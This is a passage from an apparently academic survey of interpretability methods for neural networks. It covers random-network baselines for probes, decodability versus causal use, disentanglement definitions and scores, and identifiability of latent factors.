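With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Three probing experiments used B = 100. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Later layers came closer. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The initial word vectors gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the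 trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference between trained and random was clear.

The dead salmon is an imperfect comparison because, unlike the fish, a BERT with random weights does have the information being tested for. It receives the words of the review and doesn't erase them, so a probe can correctly detect information about sentiment. The random network's result refutes the further claim that training taught the network to extract that information. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, where the layers that failed the test still contain the information. They are interested in how much the trained network adds.

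They also write that no such artefacts can remain if the randomised networks have entirely new weights. That claim is too strong, because the test only limits how often chance results pass. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty will still pass, and a researcher who tests twelve layers has twelve chances of a false positive. The salmon study was itself an argument for correcting for multiple tests. The choice of randomisation matters too. One option they list, which takes little compute, is to rotate the activations at random, but a linear probe trained on rotated activations does just as well as before, so this comparison can test claims about individual neurons but not claims about decodability.

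### Information without use

Even information that a network acquired in training may play no part in a given task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet for one typical network, a probe distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to about 63% for both, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter at random into half the strings, and probes could detect it well above chance although it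 was noise.

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a network that counts objects in pictures. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' locations with over 90% accuracy, but swapping these vectors between pictures had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same locations, yet swapping the vectors could change the answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on all 4,096 activations was at its ceiling in every layer of the model Chameleon-7B, so its accuracy could not show that intervening in layer 5 would have the largest effect.

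### Removing a concept

A more direct test of use is to delete the concept and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a concept and removed the direction w it relied on, replacing each vector h with h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1. They repeated this with new probes on the resulting vectors until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most frequent category. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this experiment, in which the words were visible to it.

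| Concept | Probe accuracy (most frequent category) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase starts are easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Removing parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses them. The evidence for dependencies is much weaker, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dependencies are important for predicting words. In a second experiment, BERT had to fill in hidden words, as it does in training. Removing dependencies and removing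 random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%, which by their own rule is no evidence of use. Removing phrase boundaries did slight harm in this experiment, so the finding that BERT doesn't use them held only in the first. That finding was also limited to the end of the network, since earlier layers may already have used the information.

Deleting a concept can damage others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the network back the correct labels and retraining its output stage. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech, but only to 74% for dependencies. However, recovery doesn't prove that the removal left other information intact, because retraining may compensate for its loss.

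In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how thoroughly an intervention changes its target and how well it spares another concept. They trained separate probes to judge the results. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". Elazar's removal method spared the other noun's number fairly well (0.78 out of 1) but scored only 0.33 for thoroughness in BERT's last layer, meaning that after removal the judging probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. A related method that pushes the vector towards the opposite number scored 1.00 for thoroughness and 0.72 for sparing the other noun's number.

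If an attempt to remove a concept has no effect, the concept may still be present. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of removal itself, since the subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural. It is therefore unclear what a vector with number removed should look like, or whether a probe trained on ordinary vectors can be used to evaluate it.

Researchers can also disable a component of the network instead of a concept, but backup pathways can then hide the component's role. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting just one component to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still has the right value. Someone who tests them one at a time this way would conclude that the network uses neither, although setting both to 0 makes the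 output always 0. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 reveals its influence, because the output changes to 1.

Language models can compensate for a disabled attention head, a behavior that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named after the many-headed monster. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this compensation in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by disabling the head. A small effect from disabling one head is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that head.

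### Two concepts that always agree

Correlated concepts are the hardest case. Suppose a network chooses between the verbs "lock" and "locks" using a single activation s, which is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The network stores nothing about any other noun. A researcher collects sentences in which the second noun always has the same number as the subject, such as "the boy with the key" and "the boys with the keys". A linear probe on s predicts the second noun's number perfectly, even on new sentences of this kind, and would easily outperform a probe trained on random labels. If she then removes the direction the probe found, she deletes s, and the network can no longer choose the right verb. She would be wrong to conclude from these results that the network uses the second noun's number, because s encodes only the subject's number.

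She needs sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where the two nouns differ in number. Her probe will get the second noun's number wrong every time. If the network stored that number in another activation n, a new probe trained on mixed sentences would find it, and changing n alone would leave the verb unchanged. The second noun's number would then be decodable but unused. For this reason, Canby and colleagues trained their judging probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. These probes recovered the subject's number from BERT's last layer with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%, so BERT carries information about the other noun's number even though verb agreement doesn't require it.

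A single probe can also mix used and unused information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. Of the 200 features most closely aligned with the direction, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. A larger effect was expected from the first group because it was chosen partly for its influence on the answer, and the difference was smaller on held-out data (12% against 8.5%). The low overlap is more informative, because it means that much of what the probe's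 direction picks up has little to do with the model's answer.

### Why unused information can still matter

Information can matter even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a hospital shares vectors that a network computed from patients' notes, and someone can recover diagnoses from the vectors. This breaches the patients' privacy even if the network never used the diagnoses. The usual safeguards for probing don't apply here, because an attacker can choose the strongest probe available, and the diagnoses are still exposed even if an untrained network would have exposed them too. The removal method that Elazar and colleagues used was originally proposed for guarding protected attributes, such as a person's gender. For that purpose, traces that survive the removal are a serious failure, even if the network ignores them.

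A network can also start using information that it previously ignored. Ravichander and colleagues note that when people reuse a network's sentence vectors for a new task, they can use a probe to find out what information is available, however it got there. Canby and colleagues likewise distinguish between whether a model already uses a property and whether fine-tuning (further training on a new task) could make it do so. If a bank finds that its model contains information about applicants' ethnicity but doesn't use it in lending decisions, that finding applies only to the current model, and the bank would have to test again after any further training.

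## Disentanglement and the scores that measure it

Disentanglement concerns how a representation arranges information among its coordinates, such as whether tense has coordinates of its own or shares them all with sentiment. A probe can show that a layer carries information about tense without showing how that information is arranged. Researchers usually measure disentanglement on data whose factors they know, by comparing the learned coordinates with those factors and summarizing the comparison as a score, usually from 0 to 1. The scores are based on different definitions of a good arrangement, so the same representation can get a perfect score by one method and zero by another.

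### Two definitions

Suppose that d factors z₁, z₂, … lie behind an input, and that a network turns the input into m coordinates ẑ₁, ẑ₂, …. Under the usual definition, the representation is disentangled if every factor has one coordinate and every coordinate depends on its factor alone:

ẑⱼ = hⱼ(z_π(j))

Here π is a permutation, because the order of the coordinates doesn't matter, and each hⱼ is an invertible function. In a stricter version, hⱼ may only rescale the factor. For an object with position p and colour c, the vector (−c, 2p) satisfies both versions and (c³, p) satisfies only the looser one. The vector (p + c, p − c) satisfies neither.

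Higgins and colleagues start from transformations of the world, such as moving or recolouring the object. Suppose that these form a group G that splits into independent subgroups G₁, G₂, …, each of which changes one aspect of the world. Let f be the map from a state w of the world to the representation. They require, first, that

g · f(w) = f(g · w) for every transformation g and state w

In other words, transforming the world and then encoding it must give the same vector as encoding it and then applying a matching transformation to the vector. Second, each subgroup must change only its own subspace. That subspace may have several dimensions and need not line up with the axes, as with (p + c, p − c).

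This definition depends on the choice of subgroups. One can treat sideways and vertical movement as two subgroups or as a single subgroup for position, and a representation may be disentangled only under the second choice. Some groups can be split in ways that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same. Until someone has a method for that, people have to choose the division, much as they choose the list of factors under the usual definition.

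### A factor with no natural axis

The two definitions give different results for orientation. If one coordinate stores the angle, in degrees, of an arrow that can point in any direction, nearly identical pictures of the arrow at 359° and 1° get values at opposite ends of the scale. Changing the numbering doesn't help, because any continuous function that assigns one number to each direction gives the same number to some pair of opposite directions. An ordinary network computes a continuous function, so it cannot satisfy the usual definition for an arrow that turns full circle.

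Two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), are enough to represent the arrow's angle. Nearby angles stay close together, and turning the arrow rotates this vector around the origin. Higgins and colleagues construct such a representation for their grid world, in which an object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one and colours also run in a cycle. Horizontal position, vertical position and colour each get a circle, so the representation has six coordinates. A network they trained on this world represented each factor along a line instead, which puts the two ends of the cycle far apart.

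Under their definition, a disentangled representation can separate an object's orientation from its colour, but it has to keep three-dimensional orientation in a single subspace. Rotations about the three axes are not independent of each other, because turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the reverse order.

Even this more generous definition fails for some pictures. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove that no continuous encoder can give transformations such as rotation their own subspace for all possible images. One of their examples is an equilateral triangle with a minute dent in one corner. After a turn of 120°, the picture looks almost the same, but the subspace for orientation has to change by a third of a full turn,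 so the encoder's output must jump between two nearly identical pictures. A completely black image is the same after every rotation, so it has no orientation to store.

The theorem covers every image, including blank ones, and they acknowledge that it doesn't determine how closely a network could approximate the ideal on a real dataset. Their experiments suggest that the difficulty also arises in practice. They trained three kinds of variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When the data contained only the digit 4, a single coordinate mostly captured rotation. With all ten digits, every model spread rotation over many coordinates. They also trained a model using the amount each picture had been rotated, with two coordinates reserved for rotation. On 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the input shape with a different, more stereotypical one.

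Bouchacourt and colleagues respond by dropping the subspaces. They call a representation disentangled if it comes with one operation for each kind of transformation, which may change the whole vector. This removes the jumps, but the requirement is very weak. If an encoder loses no information, such operations always exist, and the only difficulty is learning them. Even raw pixels qualify, with rotating the image as the operation.

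In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) keep the parts of a representation separate but let each part have several coordinates. They identify factors by how each one acts on the observed data (for example, by which pixels it changes) rather than by how often its values occur with those of other factors. Many definitions allow two coordinates for orientation, but most reported scores do not.

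### Three scores

Researchers on causal representation learning mostly use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with one coordinate, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |Corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

The correlation can be Pearson or Spearman. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so a coordinate also gets the maximum score when it is a strictly increasing but nonlinear function of its factor.

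Linear R² uses the measure of explained variance from the previous section. A weighted sum of all the coordinates, with weights wⱼ and a constant bⱼ, predicts each factor, and the score is the average over factors:

R² = (1/d) · Σⱼ [1 − E[(zⱼ − wⱼ·ẑ − bⱼ)²] / Var(zⱼ)]

The prediction can use every coordinate, so R² measures whether a linear map can recover the factors, regardless of how much the coordinates mix them.

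Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the DCI scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in 2018. A researcher trains a probe to predict each factor and records a table of importances, where Rᵢⱼ is how much coordinate i contributes to predicting factor j. For disentanglement, she converts each coordinate's row into proportions pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ and measures how concentrated they are:

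Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ) / log d

This is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score D averages the Dᵢ, weighting each coordinate by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with log m in place of log d, and is 1 if each factor is accounted for by a single coordinate. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error, averaged over factors. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the scores, points out that informativeness depends on how powerful the probe is.

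Suppose there are two factors and a coordinate has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for them. With base-2 logarithms, the sum is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469 and log d is 1, so the coordinate scores 0.531. This is surprisingly low for a coordinate with nine-tenths of its importance on one factor. If a second coordinate has importances of 0 and 1, it scores 1. The two coordinates have equal weight, so D is the average of their scores, 0.77. The first coordinate's score also depends on how many factors the researcher lists. If the researcher adds eight factors for which the coordinate has no importance, the sum is unchanged but log d rises to 3.322, and the score rises to 0.86.

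The three scores can disagree completely because they measure different properties. If p and c are independent and vary equally, (p + c, p − c) has an MCC of 0.71, an R² of 1 and a disentanglement score of 0. For the arrow, (cos θ, sin θ) has an R² of only 0.61 if all angles are equally common, because an angle isn't a weighted sum of its sine and cosine. The better of its two coordinates has a correlation of 0.78 with the angle if one counts from −180° to 180°, but only 0.55 if one starts counting 45° further round. So a representation that is ideal by the symmetry definition gets a mediocre MCC that depends on an arbitrary choice of where one starts counting.

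### More than 12,000 models

In the field's best-known test of its own methods, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, all variational autoencoders with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and tried each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training). The seven datasets contained simple images with known factors: flat shapes in plain, coloured or noisy variants, and pictures of cars, toys and solid objects.

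The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in models' scores on average, and method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, so someone who trains a few models by a new method and reports the best one could easily mistake luck for progress.

Practitioners also had no reliable way to identify the runs that happened to turn out well. All the scores require known factors, which unsupervised methods are supposed to do without, and measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the better models. Locatello and colleagues tested whether a setting chosen on one dataset would work on another. It did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. The figure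 was 54.9%, barely above chance, when both the dataset and the score changed.

They compared six scores, including DCI disentanglement but not MCC or R². Five of them tended to rank models similarly, with strong agreement on three of the datasets of flat shapes and only mild agreement on the other datasets. The sixth, Modularity, measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, and its rankings mostly did not match those of the other five. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores differ systematically in how they estimate the relation between coordinates and factors.

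An objective can fail to produce the property it was designed for. For each coordinate, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs an average and a spread, and training uses a value drawn at random from the distribution they define. The penalties mostly made these random values less correlated with each other. But stronger penalties generally made the averages, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. Only one of the methods, which directly penalises correlation between the averages, kept that correlation consistently low.

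The study also proves that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data and the model. Separately, its experiments show that any assumptions implicit in the six methods were not enough to produce good results reliably.

Higher scores also did not bring the benefit many researchers had expected from disentanglement, which was that a later model could learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They acknowledge that this evidence against disentanglement is limited because few of the models were well disentangled. They also tested only one kind of task and did not examine fairness or interpretability.

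### Factors that go together

In these datasets every combination of factors was equally common, but in real data factors can correlate. For example, tall people usually have long feet. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models with the same six methods to find out what happens when two factors correlate. They sampled images so that, for instance, large objects mostly appeared from certain viewing angles.

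The methods generally failed to separate the correlated factors. Among 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version of this dataset, even the one with the best DCI score used two coordinates that each mixed size with viewing angle. One coordinate followed the line along which size and viewing angle increase together, and the other ran across that line.

Träuble and colleagues explain why training favours this result. A variational autoencoder treats its coordinates as independent. If one coordinate stood for height and another for foot length, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur, and would fit the data worse than a model with one coordinate for overall size. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that fits correlated data perfectly must be entangled, so the training objective favours entanglement on such data.

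Träuble and colleagues argue that a single coordinate for size, even if it describes such data well, will work badly when the correlation changes, for example in people of a different age. They also argue that a decision about someone should not depend on a protected attribute just because the two correlated in the training data. Both of their remedies need extra information. A few labels are enough to realign the mixed coordinates after training. Alternatively, one can train on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video.

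### A circuit with four factors

Correlation also distorts the scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) examined how trustworthy they are. Its search of major conferences from 2020 to 2025 found 62 papers on causal representation learning and the related field of nonlinear independent component analysis, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

Their running example is a resistor with a current flowing through it. Sensors can measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V, so it is natural to list four factors. But two laws connect them:

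R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is a property of the material. T and I determine the other two factors, so the circuit has four factors but an effective dimensionality of two, which is the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints. A network can store only (T, I) without losing information, but storing all four is also valid. Which description is better depends on how it will be used.

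The scores were tested on representations computed directly from known factors, without training any networks, so any error would come from the scores themselves and not from training.

| Constructed representation | Example for the circuit |
|---|---|
| Rescaled | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
| Curved | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |
| Mixed | Four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V |
| Incomplete | (T, I) |
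| Duplicated | Several rescaled copies of each factor |
| Duplicated and curved | One curved version of each factor, plus combinations such as T × I |
| Mixed, with extra coordinates | Ten different weighted sums of the four factors |
| Distributed | V spread over a₁ and a₂, where V = √(a₁² + a₂²) |
| Noise | Random numbers unrelated to the circuit |

They propose four properties that a good score should have:

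1. It depends only on the representation, and not on how strongly the factors correlate.
2. It is 1 if the representation keeps every factor that can vary freely, and below 1 if it loses any of them.
3. It does not change when a representation has extra coordinates but recovers the factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for noise.

None of the scores they tested has all four.

### How the scores fail

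MCC lacks the first property, and a small calculation shows why. Let two factors have a correlation of ρ, and let each coordinate contain one factor plus a fraction ε of the other: ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂. If both factors have the same variance, each coordinate's correlation with its main factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the score is 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, and 0.999 when ρ is 0.99. The score rises even though the amount of mixing stays the same, because the factors become so alike that a blend of them resembles both. In their experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed representations.

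R² is stable here, but only because it is a weaker test that gives a mixed representation a perfect score whether or not the factors correlate. DCI disentanglement separates clean representations from mixed ones better than MCC does, but it falls almost to zero with any substantial mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, since a mixed representation still contains all the factors and should score differently from a useless one. For a researcher who wants one factor per coordinate, a score near zero is correct, and she can use the informativeness score to check whether the factors are present at all.

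The second property concerns lost factors. They computed MCC over matched pairs only, so a representation that keeps one of ten independent factors still scores 1. R² correctly falls to about 0.1. Their results for DCI conflict. They prove that disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 in this case, because a factor that no coordinate predicts has no importance anywhere and drops out of the weighted average. Their summary accordingly reports perfect disentanglement after nine of ten factors are lost, but when they discuss the experiment, they describe the score as declining steadily.

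The discrepancy may come from how the importances are scaled. Some probes scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even for a factor they cannot predict. A single surviving coordinate would then have an importance of 1 for all ten factors and a disentanglement score of 0. Without this scaling, it would have an importance of 1 for only one factor and a score of 1. Informativeness would drop to about 0.1 under either convention, so reporting disentanglement without informativeness is risky.

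The scores can also be misleading when a representation omits a redundant factor. If the missing factor is the cube of another, a probe can predict it from the one that remains, and R² and DCI stay near 1, as they should. If it depends on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores reflects the fact that no information has been lost. Redundancy can also lower the DCI score of a perfect representation. For example, temperature determines resistance, so a flexible probe may use the temperature coordinate to predict both, which makes that coordinate appear to mix the two factors.

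Extra coordinates can make scores too low or too high. When each factor is spread over several coordinates, as with a sine and a cosine, MCC can use only one of them. It fell from about 0.85 with twice as many coordinates as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although every factor remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 for these representations. But for mixed representations, it rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of coordinates went from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, although the mixing did not decrease. Joshi and colleagues call R² robust to extra coordinates in one place and mark it as failing in another. It is safer to treat it as failing, because R² collapsed for the duplicated and curved representation. These results matter for sparse autoencoders, which typically have far more features than there are labelled factors. Even a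 deserved high DCI score describes what a coordinate predicts, and steering with that coordinate may still work poorly.

The most striking failure concerns noise. With half as many coordinates as samples, and as many coordinates as factors, random numbers had an MCC of 0.83. MCC picks the best match for each factor, and with few samples some coordinate will match by chance. A correlation between unrelated variables varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n samples, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly

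√(2 log m / n)

where the logarithm is the natural one. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n governs the problem and that MCC is unreliable above a ratio of about 0.1. Their own formula doesn't support this. It depends mainly on the number of samples, and only weakly on the number of coordinates. Next to the 0.83, they list a theoretical value of 0.48, which is what the formula gives for 10 coordinates and 20 samples. (They attribute the gap to an approximation that is loose for such small numbers.) With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, the ratio is still a half but the formula gives less than 0.05. With 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, it gives about 0.2 at a ratio of ten. So the 0.83 is a warning about tiny samples, and one shouldn't expect noise to score that highly whenever a model is large.

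DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated for noise, while R² stayed near 0 throughout. The advantage of R² is that the researcher fits its weights on some samples and scores them on others, so chance matches in the first set don't raise the score.

### Remedies

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers always score random numbers too, with the same numbers of samples, coordinates and factors, and publish the result next to the real one. This null baseline takes little compute and measures the effect of chance directly, so the disputed ratio is unnecessary. They also recommend checking first whether the factors are independent. They consider all three scores reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many coordinates as factors. For correlated factors, they prefer R². For representations with extra coordinates, they trust no single score and suggest using several,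 then comparing the results with those for a representation of matching size.

A researcher who follows the advice to use R² for correlated factors is no longer measuring disentanglement, because R² doesn't distinguish a disentangled representation from a mixed one. The noise baseline doesn't help either, because a mixed representation scores far better than noise. A more useful comparison would be to mix the true factors deliberately and score the result. If that mixture also gets an MCC of 0.97, then 0.97 is not evidence of separation on that dataset.

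All of these remedies require known factors. The tests also leave out categorical factors, such as shape, and encoders whose output is partly random. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically studied how often the failures occur with trained networks.

### Testing whether a coordinate measures one thing

A newer score, from Yao, Huang and colleagues' *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025), is designed for factors that influence each other. It treats each learned coordinate as a measuring instrument that should respond only to the variable it is meant to measure. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + e, where z₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.1. A coordinate that measures z₁ perfectly then predicts z₂ with an R² of 0.91, although it contains no information about z₂ beyond what z₁ provides. A high R² therefore doesn't show which of the two variables the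 coordinate measures.

Yao and colleagues instead test whether a coordinate is still related to a variable once all the other variables are held fixed. A coordinate for height correlates with foot length, but among people of exactly the same height it has no relation to foot length. Their score, Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX), repeats this test for every coordinate j and variable i. Let Vⱼᵢ be 1 if the coordinate is supposed to depend on the variable and 0 if not, and let Wⱼᵢ be 1 if the test finds a dependence and 0 if not. T-MEX counts the disagreements:

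T-MEX = number of pairs (j, i) with Vⱼᵢ ≠ Wⱼᵢ

The best T-MEX score is 0. The researcher decides what to expect, so she can allow a group of coordinates to measure two variables jointly if that is all her theory guarantees. But the score depends heavily on the statistical test. A weak test misses contamination, and a strong one with plenty of data counts a trace of contamination the same as a large amount. Joshi and colleagues judge that T-MEX only partly meets their requirements on correlation and noise, and fails those on lost factors and extra coordinates.

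Yao and colleagues also connect the score to usefulness, a link that Locatello and colleagues had found no sign of. They simulated five variables to estimate the effect of one on another while adjusting for a third, hidden variable that influences both. Each of three representations was supposed to measure only the hidden variable.

| Representation | T-MEX | R² for the hidden variable | R² for two other variables |
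|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

T-MEX closely followed the error in the estimated effect, but R² did not. R² is misleading here because the contaminated representation predicts the two unwanted variables less well than the clean one does.

How closely a representation must match the hidden variables depends on the question it is used to answer. For some kinds of adjustment, any invertible function of the hidden variables is enough, even one that mixes them together. But if the hidden variable is the outcome, a nonlinear monotonic transformation of it will generally give the wrong average effect, even though its Spearman MCC would be perfect.

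They tested the second kind of question on videos of ants from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how often ants groom each other. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming and considered only those with an accuracy above 80%. An accurate model can still give a wrong estimate of the effect if it makes different mistakes for exposed and unexposed ants. Models with a T-MEX of 0 estimated the effect with less error on average than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). Computing this error directly requires labelled videos that closely resemble the whole experiment. T-MEX can be computed from a less representative sample, but someone still has to label the grooming in those videos.

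## Identifiability and causal variables

Disentanglement scores compare a learned representation with known factors. A method can be expected to find those factors only if they are identifiable, meaning that the data and the researcher's assumptions determine them. If they are not, two researchers can fit the same data perfectly and get different coordinates without either making a mistake.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of data:

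P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

One of their examples is a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, it can be learned from enough tosses. In a second version, a program replaces the coin. It draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the pairs (1, 2) and (5, 10) give the same distribution of tosses. Even an unlimited number of tosses would identify only the ratio. All pairs with the same ratio form an equivalence class.

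### Recovery up to a class of changes

Let g be the unknown process that turns factors z into an observation, and let f be an encoder. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues say that f identifies the factors up to a class of functions if

f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in the class

An identifiability theorem states conditions under which every encoder that fits the data must satisfy this. Three classes are standard, and the examples use the resistor circuit's temperature T and current I, the two quantities that can vary freely.

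| Class | Form of h | Example for (T, I) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | h(z) = PDz, where P reorders the coordinates and D rescales each one | (−2I, 3T) |
| Coordinatewise nonlinear | each coordinate is a smooth invertible function of one factor | (I³, tanh T) |
| Affine | h(z) = Az + b, with A invertible | (T + I + 5, T − I) |

If a method recovers variables up to permutation and scaling, a researcher still has to find out which coordinate is temperature, and she doesn't know its units or whether it rises or falls as the circuit heats up. But if the coordinate changes twice as much in one test as in another, so does the temperature. She can't make that comparison if the method recovers each variable only up to a continuous, invertible nonlinear function. She can still tell whether the temperature changed and put the tests in order of temperature (possibly reversed), because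 a continuous invertible function of one number either always rises or always falls.

After affine mixing, equal steps in temperature produce equal steps in the vector, and a linear probe with enough labels can recover temperature exactly. But temperature may not correspond to any single coordinate. An affine guarantee therefore supports claims about what the whole vector contains, which is enough for some tasks, but not about what any one coordinate means.

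### Two normal factors and a rotation

Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new coordinates u and v each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0. Because they are jointly normal, they are therefore independent. If a decoder produces the data from (z₁, z₂), a second decoder can rotate (u, v) back to (z₁, z₂) and then apply the first. The two decoders generate identical data from different factors, so the data provide no evidence for one over the other.

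Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting. Apart from its means, a normal distribution is described entirely by its variances and covariances. Ten observed variables have 55 of these, which is too few to determine the 100 unknown weights in a linear mixing of ten factors. They add that variational autoencoders have the same problem because they usually assume normal latent variables.

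If the mixing is linear, independent factors can be identified as long as they are not normally distributed. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the new coordinates are dependent because when one is near its maximum, the other must be near 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover the factors up to order, sign and scale.

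### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixing

Once the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, avoiding normal distributions no longer helps. Georges Darmois published the essential construction in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

If x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, this is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so the new variable is independent of height, and one could treat the two as the factors behind the data. But weight is also independent of a person's height percentile among people of the same weight, and one could equally start from any smooth blend of height and weight. Stretching each variable afterwards can give it whatever distribution the true factors have. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable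 could count as a factor based on independence alone. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999.

Locatello and colleagues state this in terms of disentanglement in their impossibility theorem. If z consists of two or more independent factors and has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere.

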